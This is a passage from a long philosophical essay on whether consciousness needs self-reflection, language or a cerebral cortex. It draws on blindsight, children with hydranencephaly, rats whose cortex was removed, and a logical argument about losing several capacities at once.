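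In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why*, the blogger Rival Voices guesses instead that Yudkowsky equates having experience with what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. On this reading, the refrigerator light is off until someone looks. But this guess doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's doubts about flow. The climber's information about the next hold controls her actions, so if access were enough, she would be conscious throughout the climb. His doubts make sense only if consciousness requires her to be reflecting on her own state at that moment.

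Rob Bensinger, another colleague, has his own view, though he is often grouped with Yudkowsky in this dispute. In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, he writes that he does not know exactly what Yudkowsky thinks. He finds it fairly plausible that self-reflection matters, but knows of no strong positive reason to accept this. He tentatively guesses that consciousness evolved in response to language, because once our ancestors could describe themselves to one another in detail, they came under pressure to have a single coherent inner story to tell. He puts the chance that chickens are conscious at perhaps 10% to 40%, and gives newborns about the same.

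Bensinger adds that his argument is about how consciousness evolved, and that an individual may not need language to develop it. He could therefore accept everything in Brother John's case and keep his argument. No human patient can test an evolutionary requirement like this one, because a patient who loses language still has a brain that evolved among speakers.

Tomasik had already responded to a similar remark of Yudkowsky's. He finds the view interesting, but thinks it "overly parochial" to count a process as conscious only if a sufficiently complex act of self-reflection picks it out. He asks the reader to imagine simplifying a reflective brain step by step until only a few lines of computer code remain, which print the question "Does it feel like something to see red?" and then compute an answer. That program reflects on itself in a rudimentary way, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious.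 He also asks why the reflection has to take place inside the same head. If it doesn't, a fish might become conscious when neuroscientists watch its brain activity closely enough.

These examples show that "self-reflection" has no sharp boundary and that a very simple version of it is probably not sufficient for consciousness, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. Bensinger answers the charge of parochialism well by comparing consciousness to a piston steam engine. Someone who had never seen inside one might suppose that all machines are steam engines to some slight degree, but a steam engine needs particular parts and does not run at all without them. This answer doesn't help Yudkowsky much, since someone who has never seen inside the engine cannot tell which parts it needs. The usual way to find out is to remove a part and see whether the engine still runs, but removing self-monitoring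 may also remove our way of telling whether consciousness remains.

Tomasik's other argument concerns what people value. He quotes the philosopher Carl Shulman, who imagines that sleeping in a certain place gives him a strong reward that he never notices. He comes to want to sleep there, and he would not call that desire a mistake just because he never noticed the reward. Shulman's example is persuasive about desires, but it leaves open whether the unnoticed reward felt like anything, which somebody who cares only about experiences would need to know.

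### Imagined losses

When people have no real patient as an example, they sometimes use a thought experiment. They imagine a toothache, then take away their name, their past, their inner voice and the thought that they are the one in pain. Because the toothache seems to remain, they may conclude too quickly that it never depended on the rest.

Someone who imagines pain without self-awareness still has all her own capacities. She has to remember what she has subtracted and inspect the imagined pain to see whether it is still there. As Tomasik points out, any emotion that we can imagine from the inside is one that we are reflecting on. She has therefore imagined a pain that she is reflecting on and labelled it "unreflected". The exercise would seem to succeed even if pain required self-awareness, so it makes too many capacities look dispensable.

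Tomasik worries about the opposite error. Because every emotion we can imagine comes with reflection, we may conclude that reflection is what makes emotions matter. People can also imagine losing consciousness while keeping all their capacities. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky says that people who concentrate on their own awareness tend to think, among other things, that they could imagine eliminating some part of themselves without changing their behaviour. If people can imagine experience and the capacities each existing without the other equally easily, their imagination is a poor guide to which can exist alone.

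Language is a partial exception, because people can imagine a toothache without using words. Tomasik imagines a person raised by wolves who never learned to speak but whose brain is otherwise much like his own, and most people will agree that this person has experiences. Even for language, though, deaf children who spend years without one are much better evidence than an imagined case.

### Blindsight

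When a patient cannot report, doctors and relatives judge whether she is conscious by what she does. But some abilities seem to outlast the experience that normally goes with them. The best-known example is *blindsight*, a rare result of damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The patient reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet information from that part can still guide her actions.

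In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) writes a dialogue among three voices he recognises in his own thinking. The sceptic, Skepticus, describes a patient who reported being blind across the entire visual field but walked the length of a corridor, skilfully avoiding obstacles. Skepticus argues that if the brain can control behaviour like this without conscious sight, then similar behaviour in an animal is no evidence that the animal consciously sees.

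Moderus, the moderate voice, calls such cases fascinating abnormalities. Nobody has shown that unfelt versions of joy and fear drive human behaviour in general. When a small child laughs at a toy or a dog races after a ball, the best explanation is that they are enjoying themselves. Supposing otherwise would imply a strange difference between their minds and ours, for which we have no evidence.

Moderus is right that "no evidence" is too strong. Behaviour that usually goes with experience makes experience more likely, even if there are exceptions. The patient in the corridor was awake and able to talk, and presumably heard the footsteps and felt the floor. The case suggests that a person can lose conscious sight and keep some of the behaviour that sight normally guides, but not that anyone could walk down that corridor while experiencing nothing.

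Blindsight is still a reason not to infer consciousness from behaviour alone, as the argument from capacity removal often does. If a patient has lost X and can no longer report her experience, her avoiding obstacles does not establish that she consciously sees them. Investigators who rely on behaviour may count a patient as conscious when she has kept her abilities but lost the experience, and so conclude that consciousness requires less than it does. The risk of this error is small for Brother John, who could describe his attacks later, and much greater for newborns and for children born without most of the cortex.

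Skepticus also argues that, on some higher-order theories, experiences cause people to report them but do almost nothing else. If that were true, we could learn very little about anyone's consciousness from behaviour other than report. Moderus replies that he went back to a museum in Paris because he had enjoyed it the year before, and that the enjoyment itself influenced his decision. The reply is sensible, but his evidence for it is his own memory and introspection. That evidence supports a role for enjoyment in adults who can reflect on what they enjoyed, and only by extension in a patient or an animal that can't.

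### Hidden qualia

The standard account of blindsight, that the patient has no visual experience, relies on the patient's own report. But people can report only those experiences that reach the parts of the brain that produce reports. *Hidden qualia* would be experiences in a person's brain that the person cannot introspect or report. If the visual pathways that survived the injury produce hidden qualia, the patient would sincerely deny seeing the obstacles in the corridor and still walk round them, even though there was an experience of them somewhere in the patient's brain. The patient's reports and behaviour in the corridor would be the same on both accounts, so they cannot show which is right.

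People on both sides of the dispute about self-reflection take this possibility seriously, though it sounds extravagant. Bensinger, whose best guess is that only humans are conscious, says he would not be shocked if some complicated systems in his own brain were suffering at this moment, independently of anything he feels. He wrote some of his notes to work out how much to worry about this, and decided that it deserved at least as much worry as chickens do. Tomasik gives the example of a person seeing a shadowy figure in the dark. Before she realises that she is afraid, a danger-detecting part of her brain may already have sent out an alarm. He thinks the alarm could count as a very simple judgement, and that no principled line separates it from her later judgement that she is scared.

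If hidden qualia exist, consciousness requires less than reports suggest. They would also weaken one of the main supports for workspace and higher-order theories. These theories start from a contrast between conscious and unconscious processing in people, which researchers draw largely by asking people what they experienced. Tomasik notes that information the brain never broadcast doesn't remain in memory, so people say they were not conscious of it. A workspace theorist would expect this, but people would say the same if they had experienced the information and immediately forgotten it, so Muehlhauser's ankle may have hurt all along.

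Still, nobody can use hidden qualia as positive evidence that a capacity is unnecessary for consciousness, because by definition no subject can confirm them. They might be present in blindsight, in many other parts of the brain, or nowhere. Even if they were real, they would show what a *part* of a brain can experience, not what a person can lose and still be conscious. The possibility of hidden qualia does, however, weaken the lesson from blindsight. An animal that avoids obstacles without reporting anything might be like the patient in the corridor, but we do not know for certain that the patient's brain contained no experience of the obstacles.

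### Tests that do not rely on report

Several groups have tried to overcome these problems by measuring the brain directly. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main candidates. Some, like the tennis test, require the patient to follow an instruction, but others don't. To find the *perturbational complexity index*, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and use EEG to measure how complex the response is. A patient passes if it is about as complex as in people who respond normally. In another test, the patient hears sequences of sounds, and researchers look for a brain response when the overall pattern changes. In the sniff test, researchers check whether she breathes in less air through her nose when there is an odour.

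To know how far to trust such a test, researchers need to know how often unconscious people pass it and how often conscious people fail it. Bayne and colleagues point out that there is no independent way to tell who is conscious, and that if there were, nobody would need the test. In practice, researchers start with people whose consciousness is not in dispute, and they identify those people mainly by their reports. A test that works well on them might be detecting consciousness or something else that goes with being able to report.

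Suppose a patient has lost all ability to monitor her own mind, and her brain gives a highly complex response to the pulse. A first-order theorist will say that she is conscious without self-monitoring, while a higher-order theorist will say that she is not conscious and the test result is a false positive. As with the brain scans of newborns, results from healthy adults can't show which theorist is right, because those adults have self-monitoring too.

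Recovery provides a partial check on tests for consciousness. If patients who pass a test are much more likely to regain full consciousness later, that counts in the test's favour. But a patient's recovery doesn't establish that she was already conscious when she took the test. By the time she can answer questions, she has also regained the capacities whose absence made her case interesting. It is much less clear what outcome could provide a similar check for infants, animals and AI systems.

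Researchers also cannot just choose the test that fits the best theory. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that specialists take seriously, many of them written with healthy adults in mind. Testing a theory also risks circularity, because it requires knowing which systems are conscious, which is what the theory's test was supposed to reveal.

Bayne and colleagues favour an approach modelled on the development of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, then built instruments that roughly agreed with touch, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct judgements made by touch. Researchers could likewise begin with several tests that agree in adults who can report their experiences. They could then apply the tests to similar groups, such as brain-injured patients or infants, and adjust their confidence in each test according to how well it agrees with the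 others. Only later would they move on to less familiar systems. The order matters because a test can be reliable in one group and misleading in another. Following a command is good evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured person, but some AI systems may follow commands without being conscious.

This is probably the best available plan, and it could shift opinion considerably. If half a dozen very different tests agreed about a group of patients, it would be stubborn to dismiss them all. But their agreement is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to share the same mistake, and tests calibrated on adults who can report might all be tracking something that accompanies reporting. The plan also assumes that consciousness has a single underlying nature, and that the brain activity which indicates it in adults still does so in a system that lacks many adult capacities, which the argument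 from capacity removal was supposed to help establish.

Even the order in which to apply the tests depends on which similarities matter for consciousness. Bayne and colleagues observe that a newborn baby is closer to a human adult than an octopus is by some measures, but the octopus is closer by others. The baby is closer in ancestry, while the octopus might well be closer in what it can do. They hope research will eventually show which measure to use, but until then anyone who ranks the two has to choose a measure beforehand.

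## Can a person be conscious without a cerebral cortex?

R lost large pieces of his cortex but kept most of it, as did almost all the other people the argument from capacity removal relies on. A few children are born with hardly any cortex, a condition called *hydranencephaly*. If these children have experiences, humans can be conscious without the part of the brain that most neuroscientists consider essential to consciousness.

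The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Neuroscientists call the older structures underneath it the subcortex. They include the thalamus and, below that, the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The midbrain is the upper part of the brainstem. All vertebrates have a midbrain, but only mammals have a cortex with the layered structure of ours.

### Why most researchers point to the cortex

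*Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis* (2024) sets out the usual view that the brainstem keeps us awake and the cortex makes us aware. In an article for ScienceAlert, the neuroscientist Peter Coppola compares the subcortex's role in this view to a television's electricity supply, which is necessary for a picture but can't produce one alone.

Much of the evidence comes from vision. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews experiments in which researchers show people nearly identical images that they sometimes notice and sometimes miss, and compare their brain activity. Koch, Massimini and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, place the activity that goes with particular experiences mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex. Blindsight also suggests that visual experience depends on the cortex, since patients with damage to the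 visual cortex report not seeing things even though their eyes still send signals to the midbrain. But someone who misses a faint image is still conscious of the room, so these comparisons help locate experiences of particular things without showing whether a person with no cortex would experience anything.

Anaesthesia is more relevant, because it seems to remove all experience at once. According to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, the perturbational complexity index works because the brain's response to a pulse is long-lasting and widespread in people who are awake or dreaming, but brief and local in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. The philosopher Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, cites a study of people coming round from anaesthesia, which found that consciousness returned only with at least a little cortical activity. However, scalp electrodes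 pick up mainly cortical activity. McAbee, Chan and Erde (2000), in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly*, note that some people with hydranencephaly live for years with a flat EEG, so they would fail the complexity test whether or not they had experiences.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, rejects the usual view that consciousness requires a cortex, but he accepts that massive damage to both sides of an adult's cortex typically leads to a vegetative state. He argues that such damage also disrupts the many parts of the brainstem that received signals from the cortex. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, examined the cases that textbooks cite as evidence that destroying the cortex causes coma. Most seemed to involve poisoning or metabolic failure, which may well have harmed deeper structures too.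 He found one clinical text that describes the lack of evidence from purely cortical damage as surprising.

Merker started from the work of the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 summed up their experience of 750 operations for epilepsy. They removed large areas of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to the patients, who stayed conscious during the removal. Damage to the brainstem, however, can cause coma even when scans show no other injury. Both findings fit the comparison with a television, since a broken power cable blacks out the whole screen while a damaged patch of screen leaves the rest of the picture. To find out whether the subcortex does more than power the cortex, we need to look at people who have a working subcortex but no cortex.

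### Merker's week at Disney World

In hydranencephaly, the brain's two hemispheres are completely or almost completely missing, and a sac takes their place (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014, *Hydranencephaly*). One cause is a stroke in the womb, after which the body absorbs the dead tissue and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives. An affected newborn may seem healthy, and doctors occasionally miss the condition for months. These children later develop cerebral palsy and often seizures, and they have a high risk of early death, but with good care some live for decades.

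Merker joined an internet group for their parents and read more than 26,000 of its messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, who had taken their children to Disney World. He filmed the children, who were between ten months and five years old, for four hours.

He found the children awake and often alert. They turned towards sounds, smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when upset. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. The children preferred particular toys, tunes or videos, and a few had learned to make a noise by kicking trinkets hung from a frame. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes a three-year-old girl whose face lit up when her parents put her baby brother in her arms.

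The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues visited four such children at home and judged, in 1999, that all four were conscious. A doctor had compared one girl's brain to a reptile's and said she would never interact with anyone. According to Science News, when Shewmon met her when she was five, she smiled back at him, brightened at happy songs and often cried at sad ones. On car rides she cried when the car stopped and calmed down when it moved again.

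Shewmon thinks a hopeless prognosis tends to come true, because a child whom everyone treats as a vegetable has little chance to develop. The prognosis can also influence how doctors interpret what they see. Coppola describes a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly whose face showed joy when she heard music. Her doctor still diagnosed a vegetative state and wrote that there can be no consciousness without the cerebral hemispheres, an assumption that would rule out consciousness whatever she did.

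Merker gives particular weight to the children's *absence seizures*, in which a person stares blankly for several seconds and then carries on as before. In other people these seizures interrupt consciousness. Parents of children with hydranencephaly recognise them easily, and one used to say her daughter was "off talking with the angels". Merker reasons that a child who can lose consciousness must have had it. But the parents see only that the child stops responding and then starts again. A child who responded to things without experiencing them could have the same seizures, so this evidence adds less than he thinks.

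### What the midbrain might do

Merker's explanation begins with the problem every animal faces of deciding what to do next. The decision depends on the animal's surroundings, the movements it could make, and its needs. The brain processes information about these in many places at once, but the animal has one body and can usually do only one thing at a time, so the information has to come together somewhere.

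The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines sight, sound and touch into a map of the surroundings and directs the gaze. It also receives signals about possible actions from the substantia nigra, a nearby group of cells, and about needs and emotions from the grey matter just below it. Merker argues that the map and these signals come together there to form a simple model of a body in a world, seen from a single point of view, and that having such a model is being conscious in the most basic sense. In his account, the cortex then adds detail to the model.

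Breathing is his best example. We don't normally notice it, because the brain can regulate it without any decision on our part. But somebody who is choking or trapped in bad air suddenly becomes conscious of a feeling of suffocation, because they now have to act. This feeling doesn't seem to require advanced thought.

Merker also points out that electrical stimulation of the midbrain and the area just above it tends to produce whole, natural-looking actions such as exploring or fleeing, while stimulation elsewhere often produces only fragments of actions. This is good evidence that the midbrain organises behaviour. The further claim that organising behaviour produces experience is a theory of consciousness, and people who hold a different theory can reject that claim while accepting everything he says about the anatomy.

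Blindsight is a difficulty for Merker's view, because the superior colliculus still guides patients' eyes while they deny seeing anything. Merker replies that the most studied patient has often reported being aware of "something". Allen-Hermanson answers that this vague awareness probably depends on surviving parts of the visual cortex.

### What 108 caregivers said

A week with five families is not much to go on. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, report the answers of 108 people caring for a child with hydranencephaly, or who had done so until the child died. Barb Aleman, who founded the parents' group, ran the survey online between March 2006 and May 2007. Of its 408 questions, 106 had some bearing on whether the children were conscious. These are some of the answers:

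| Question | Yes | No | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% | 4% | 92 |
| Can your child hear? | 93% | 0% (7% did not know) | 95 |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 91% | 9% | 94 |
| Does your child smile? | 89% | 11% | 95 |
| Does your child respond selectively to his or her own name? | 66% | 34% | 90 |
| Does your child understand what people say? | 38% | 62% | 84 |
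| Can your child see? | 31% | 30% (39% said sometimes) | 91 |
| Does your child take turns with you in play? | 16% | 84% | 88 |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 9% | 91% | 90 |

Eighty-eight caregivers answered the question about whether their child took turns in play, and most said no. Muehlhauser gives different figures, and his report presents 88 as the percentage who said yes.

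Parents may read too much into a child's behavior. Aleman and Merker reply that these parents often could have exaggerated but didn't. The parents could have taken almost any hand movement as the child touching a part that hurt, yet nine out of ten said they had never seen their child do this. Most also said their child did not give hugs or kisses. The parents also reported that hearing was better preserved than sight, which fits the usual pattern of damage in hydranencephaly, though few of them are likely to have known the anatomical reasons.

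This is a good defence of the parents as observers, but a parent who sees a child rub her knee still has to infer whether she feels pain. Of the 85 people who explained how they could tell, 70 mentioned crying or something like it, and a parent could describe the crying accurately and still be wrong about the feeling.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. The respondents were volunteers from a support group of about 200 families, and parents whose children hardly responded to anything may have been less likely to join or to answer. Twenty-nine of the children had died, so their parents answered from memory. Aleman and Merker also did not know how much cortex each child had.

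The survey does show that "vegetative state" is a poor description of many of these children. A child who calms down for her mother and stiffens for a stranger shows at least the sort of behaviour that doctors count as a sign of awareness in other patients. The survey also has a practical use. Merker writes that parents who ask for pain relief during a medical procedure sometimes find the staff surprised at the request. People can agree that a crying child should have the painkiller without settling the philosophy of consciousness.

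### No testimony, and some cortex left over

None of the children can tell us that they have experiences, and none will recover as Brother John did and describe what it was like. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that they wake, sleep and express preferences but says it is hard to tell whether they feel anything. It proposes checking whether their sleep has phases like the REM and non-REM sleep of other people. People have most of their vivid dreams during REM sleep, so finding it in these children would be some evidence that they have experiences. But the link between REM sleep and dreaming was confirmed by dream reports from people with a cortex, so it may not hold for people without one.

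The second difficulty is that most of the children have some cortex left. The neuroscientist Brian Key, whom Allen-Hermanson quotes, suggests that the more responsive children may be the ones with more working cortex. Merker replies that the leftover tissue is often abnormal or cut off from the rest of the brain. He also points out that the surviving patches often include some visual cortex and almost never include the cortex for hearing. If these patches were responsible for what the children can do, the children should see well and hear badly, but they do the opposite. The state of the nerves and the brainstem explains this much better, since the brainstem's hearing system is intact and the optic nerves are often damaged.

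That is strong evidence that the children's *hearing* does not depend on leftover cortex. It is weaker evidence about their consciousness, which might depend on some other patch. Merker lists tissue near the midline of the frontal lobes among the parts that can survive. This is close to the anterior cingulate cortex, which several of the studies that Allen-Hermanson cites connect with the return of consciousness after anaesthesia or injury. (R was conscious with about 1% of his, so it would be surprising if that region turned out to be the vital one.)

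A child with no cortex at all would avoid the problem, and a few reported children may have had none. Pavone and colleagues describe one who was still alive at three. Coppola contacted her doctors, who told him that her scans showed no remaining cortex and that she was not in a vegetative state. They said she recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with her mother in a way that seemed intentional. One clinician said that she "definitely felt emotions". The doctors shared these recollections privately, and a scan can miss a small piece of tissue.

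Examining the brain after death is more reliable. In 1926 the neurologist Gamper described a girl who had no brain tissue above the thalamus and whose thalamus did not work. She smiled normally, which shows that the brainstem can produce a smile but not that she was happy. Another child, whose post-mortem examination found no neocortex, could learn from rewards, and turned its head and made sounds when it seemed uncomfortable, but was otherwise in a vegetative state. So the children whose lack of cortex is most certain showed less impressive behaviour than Shewmon's four children, who all had some cortex left.

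### Could the midbrain have taken over?

Muehlhauser also suggests that, because a young brain is very adaptable, other regions can perhaps learn to do what the cortex normally does if it is missing from the start. In that case the children could be conscious even though people who grew up with a cortex need it to be conscious.

Merker thinks no such explanation is needed, because on his theory the midbrain was doing this job all along. That reply will persuade only people who already accept the theory. But anyone who argues that reorganisation explains why the children are conscious has to accept that they are conscious, and therefore that a cortex is not necessary in every human. It might still be necessary in adults who developed with one.

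Adults who lose their cortex fare much worse than the children do. Merker tries to explain this with a finding called the *Sprague effect*. An animal that loses the visual cortex on one side stops responding to anything in the opposite half of its field of view, but a second, well-placed injury to the midbrain restores some of these responses. It seems that the midbrain could have guided the animal all along, but the sudden loss of signals from the cortex had thrown it out of balance. Something similar may happen in a vegetative state, where a midbrain that could in principle support experience has stopped working properly. The Sprague effect makes this plausible, though it shows only that behaviour returns, not that conscious sight does.

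Allen-Hermanson is answering Barron and Klein, who use Merker's work to argue that insects are conscious. They cite studies in which subcortical activity returns as people regain consciousness. His main objection is that these studies show only that the subcortex *supports* consciousness, which everybody accepts, and not that it is enough by itself. He notes that some of them include cortical regions in the minimum needed for consciousness. He is much more cautious about the children. He thinks they may be more capable than doctors assume, and in some cases conscious, but he doubts that informal observation can establish that a particular child has no working cortex.

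Muehlhauser reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that there is not even a moderately strong case that consciousness requires a cortex, in humans or in other animals, and that no argument against this requirement is even moderately conclusive. Judging by the human evidence, that seems about right. But the children make it harder to treat the requirement as the default, because a doctor who saw them only at home and didn't know about their scans would probably never think to ask whether they were conscious.

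### Rats without a cortex

Surgeons have removed the whole cortex from animals, mostly rats, that had grown up with one. Nobody could do this to a person. The psychologist Ian Whishaw reviewed the work in 1990, and Merker and others rely on his account.

After they recover, the rats look so normal in an ordinary cage that a casual visitor would not pick them out. They stand, climb, swim, groom and sleep in the usual positions. They play and defend themselves, and both sexes can mate. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups, though not as well as other mothers. The rats also do as well as intact ones on a number of learning tests.

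Rats whose cortex has been removed no longer hoard food, have trouble controlling the tongue and jaws, and do badly on the more complex learning tasks. Shiller (2022), in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, adds that they can navigate by landmarks but cannot reason about locations more abstractly.

In 1981 Bryan Kolb and Whishaw compared rats that had lost their cortex in infancy with rats that had lost it as adults. The two groups had similar impairments, which suggests that reorganisation in a young brain cannot explain most of what the rats can still do. In one test, an object in the cage could give the rats an electric shock. Shiller reports that the rats without a cortex quickly learned to avoid it. They did not bury it in sawdust, as intact rats did, but Whishaw thought they might have been too clumsy.

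Coppola found much the same in other mammals. Cats that lost their cortex as adults still showed fear and anger, and some animals in these experiments sought human company. But according to most reports, expressions of joy disappeared. Monkeys, whose brains are more like ours, did worse. In experiments from 1914, only one of the seven monkeys that lived for more than a day after the operation recovered substantially. Another group later operated on two adult macaques, one of which could get up and walk by itself. Both groups of researchers thought their animals had not had time to recover fully, so we know little about what a monkey could do without a cortex, and even less about what an adult human could do.

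### Wide or narrow

The results most obviously suggest that rats can be conscious without a cortex, but they could also show that normal rat behavior doesn't require consciousness. Shiller raises this second possibility, while stressing that he is no expert on brain lesions.

If the operated rats are conscious, something below the cortex must produce their experiences. Perhaps the same is true in humans, as Merker believes, or perhaps humans came to rely on the cortex after our ancestors split from those of rats. Shiller also considers the odd possibility that people have two sources of experience, one in the cortex and one in the midbrain, and can't report the experiences produced by the midbrain. In all these cases, rats can be conscious without the large cortex that sets mammals apart. This makes fish and reptiles, whose midbrains are similarly organized, better candidates for consciousness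 than they seemed.

If the operated rats are not conscious, then rats can find food, avoid shocks and play without consciousness. Intact rats do these things in much the same way, so their behaviour would no longer be strong evidence that they are conscious. Consciousness might then be confined to primates, in which the cortex has taken over far more functions.

Either way, the experiments count against the moderate view that mammals in general are conscious and other vertebrates generally are not, though Shiller claims only that they make it somewhat less likely. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Someone who believes that the cortex makes mammals conscious would expect removing it to change a rat drastically, while people who think consciousness is either very common or very rare have less reason to expect that.

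The narrow reading has two weak points, however. First, an animal that *can* do something without experience may still have experiences when it does the same thing normally. The man walked down the corridor without reporting sight, but we don't infer that sighted people walk down corridors unconsciously. Second, an intact rat's cortex might give it experiences that make little difference in an ordinary cage but matter a great deal to hoarding, complex learning or joy.

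The narrow reading also depends on a sharp contrast between rats, which manage well without a cortex, and humans, who supposedly have no mind without one. Children with hydranencephaly are far more disabled than the rats, but if their caregivers are even roughly right, these children do have minds. The more we trust the survey, the less reason we have to think that humans are a special case.

Shiller is a little suspicious of the rat experiments because they fit badly with other work. In a comment on his post, Adam Shriver asked why damage to particular areas of the cortex, such as the anterior cingulate, disturbs an animal's reactions to pain if animals with no cortex can learn to avoid shocks. Shiller found this perplexing, and suggested that a damaged cortex might interfere with the midbrain in a way that a missing one could not, much as in the Sprague effect. That would explain the results,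 but he offered no direct evidence for it.

### Where opinion stands

Merker's article appeared with 27 commentaries by other researchers, and Science News counted nearly half as agreeing with him about the brainstem. Among the critics, Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees thought it unlikely that any single area of the brain could be enough for consciousness. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, welcomed the idea that animals without a cortex might be conscious, but thought that consciousness arose with complex two-way signalling like that between thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing the children or the rats do seems to require self-reflection. Merker would agree, since he was writing about experience, not self-reflection. But a higher-order theorist could use the same observation to argue that the children are not conscious.

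The commentators were not a representative sample, and fifteen years later Shiller judged that most experts still attributed human consciousness mainly to the cortex. Researchers also don't agree on how to settle the matter. Uddin (2025) quotes three leading researchers who admit that their field lacks consensus even about "approaches and relevant questions".

Coppola's review, circulated in 2023 and published in 2025, is the most thorough recent one. He concludes that the subcortex, together with a body and an environment, is enough for behaviour that suggests basic experiences, and tentatively that it is enough for the experiences too. He allows that the operated rats and cats might be behaving mechanically and feeling nothing, and he does not think the evidence decides between the main theories. His evidence supports these careful conclusions, but not the stronger claim in his article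 for the general public that it challenges most major theories because they treat the cortex as necessary.

Better evidence about the children would not be very hard to collect. In 2014 Aleman and Merker noted that nobody had done a systematic, long-term study of their behaviour or studied the physiology of their absence seizures. Detailed brain scans and regular filming of the same children at home would at least show whether the most responsive have the most surviving cortex, as Key suspects.

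## If each capacity can be lost alone, can they all be lost together?

Most of the patients who make the argument from capacity removal persuasive lost one capacity and kept nearly everything else. Brother John lost his words during an attack but could remember it afterwards, while Wearing lost his memory but could still speak. A simpler system usually lacks many capacities at once. Its consciousness can't be defended just by citing Brother John for language and Wearing for memory, because neither case shows what would happen to someone with both losses.

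### From each to all

Even if each capacity can be missing in someone who is conscious, it doesn't follow that all of them can be missing at once. Similarly, a twin-engine airliner can stay in the air with either engine off, but not for long with both off.

In symbols, let C mean that a system is conscious and let X₁ to Xₙ be the capacities. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "it is possible that". The single-loss cases support a list of separate claims:

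◇(C ∧ ¬X₁), ◇(C ∧ ¬X₂), …, ◇(C ∧ ¬Xₙ)

The tempting conclusion is a single, much stronger claim:

◇(C ∧ ¬X₁ ∧ ¬X₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Xₙ)

It doesn't follow, because the person who is conscious without X₁ may be conscious only because she still has X₂.

It is sometimes safe to infer that capacities that can each be lost alone can also be lost together. If one person stays conscious after losing a finger and another after losing an ear, we can expect a third who has lost both to be conscious too, because we already have good reason to think that fingers and ears do nothing to produce consciousness. But when a patient stays conscious without X, we can't tell from that loss alone whether X did nothing for her consciousness or whether something else could do the same job.

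### Any two of three

Suppose that a system is conscious if and only if it has at least two of three capacities, X, Y and Z. This rule is invented, but it shows exactly how the inference fails. There are eight possible combinations:

| What the system has | What it lacks | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | Nothing | Yes |
| Y and Z | X | Yes |
| X and Z | Y | Yes |
| X and Y | Z | Yes |
| X | Y and Z | No |
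| Y | X and Z | No |
| Z | X and Y | No |
| None | X, Y and Z | No |

Suppose a creature is conscious only if it has at least two of the capacities X, Y and Z. Neurologists find one patient without X, another without Y and a third without Z, and all three are conscious. They correctly report that none of the three capacities is necessary. But they would be wrong to infer that a creature with none of them, or with only one, might well be conscious.

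The neurologists could also go wrong by looking for whatever all the conscious patients had in common. The patient without X kept Y and Z, the patient without Y kept X and Z, and the patient without Z kept X and Y, so no single capacity was present in all three. The neurologists might conclude that consciousness depends on some undiscovered fourth thing, when it depends on the three capacities they ruled out.

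The problem gets worse as the number of capacities grows. With ten capacities, there are ten ways to remove one, 45 ways to remove two, and 1,023 ways to remove at least one. Even if there were a patient for each capacity who had lost only that one, these patients would test only ten of the 1,023 combinations.

At least one serious theory, global workspace theory, has roughly this structure. On this theory, the broadcast that makes information conscious could presumably continue if any one of the systems receiving it failed. If they all failed, nothing would be left to receive it. A workspace theorist can therefore accept that consciousness survives any single loss that leaves the broadcast intact, and still deny that it could survive the loss of all the receiving systems.

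### Redundancy and compensation

Brains could follow a rule like this because of *redundancy*, which means that either of two parts can do the same job alone. The two hemispheres are the clearest example. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a large literature suggesting that one hemisphere is sufficient for consciousness. That literature includes studies of people who have had a hemisphere removed, and of people in whom doctors briefly put one hemisphere to sleep with an injected drug (the Wada test).

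People can do well with one working hemisphere. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a boy who had his right hemisphere surgically disconnected at 14. Three years later he was attending an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. Other patients have managed without the left hemisphere. So neither hemisphere is necessary for consciousness in humans, but these cases give no reason to think a person could be conscious with neither. The only people who come close to lacking both are children with hydranencephaly. Researchers argue about whether these children are conscious because the single-hemisphere cases don't settle the question.

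The other possibility is *compensation*, in which the remaining parts change after a loss and take over some of what the lost parts did. Neuroscience News' *Brain scans reveal how the human brain compensates* describes six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood and whose remaining hemisphere had unusually strong connections between its networks. A commentary on this work, *Functional connectivity after hemispherectomy*, suggests that the networks may develop according to a built-in plan whether there are two hemispheres or one, but describes this as speculative.

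Timing can help distinguish redundancy from compensation. The Wada test puts a hemisphere to sleep for only a few minutes, which leaves little time for rewiring, so redundancy better explains whatever the patient can still do. A child who recovers over several years may well have compensated. Compensation can also make a second loss more harmful than it would have been alone, because if Y has taken over the work of X, removing Y removes both functions.

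### Massimini's last axon

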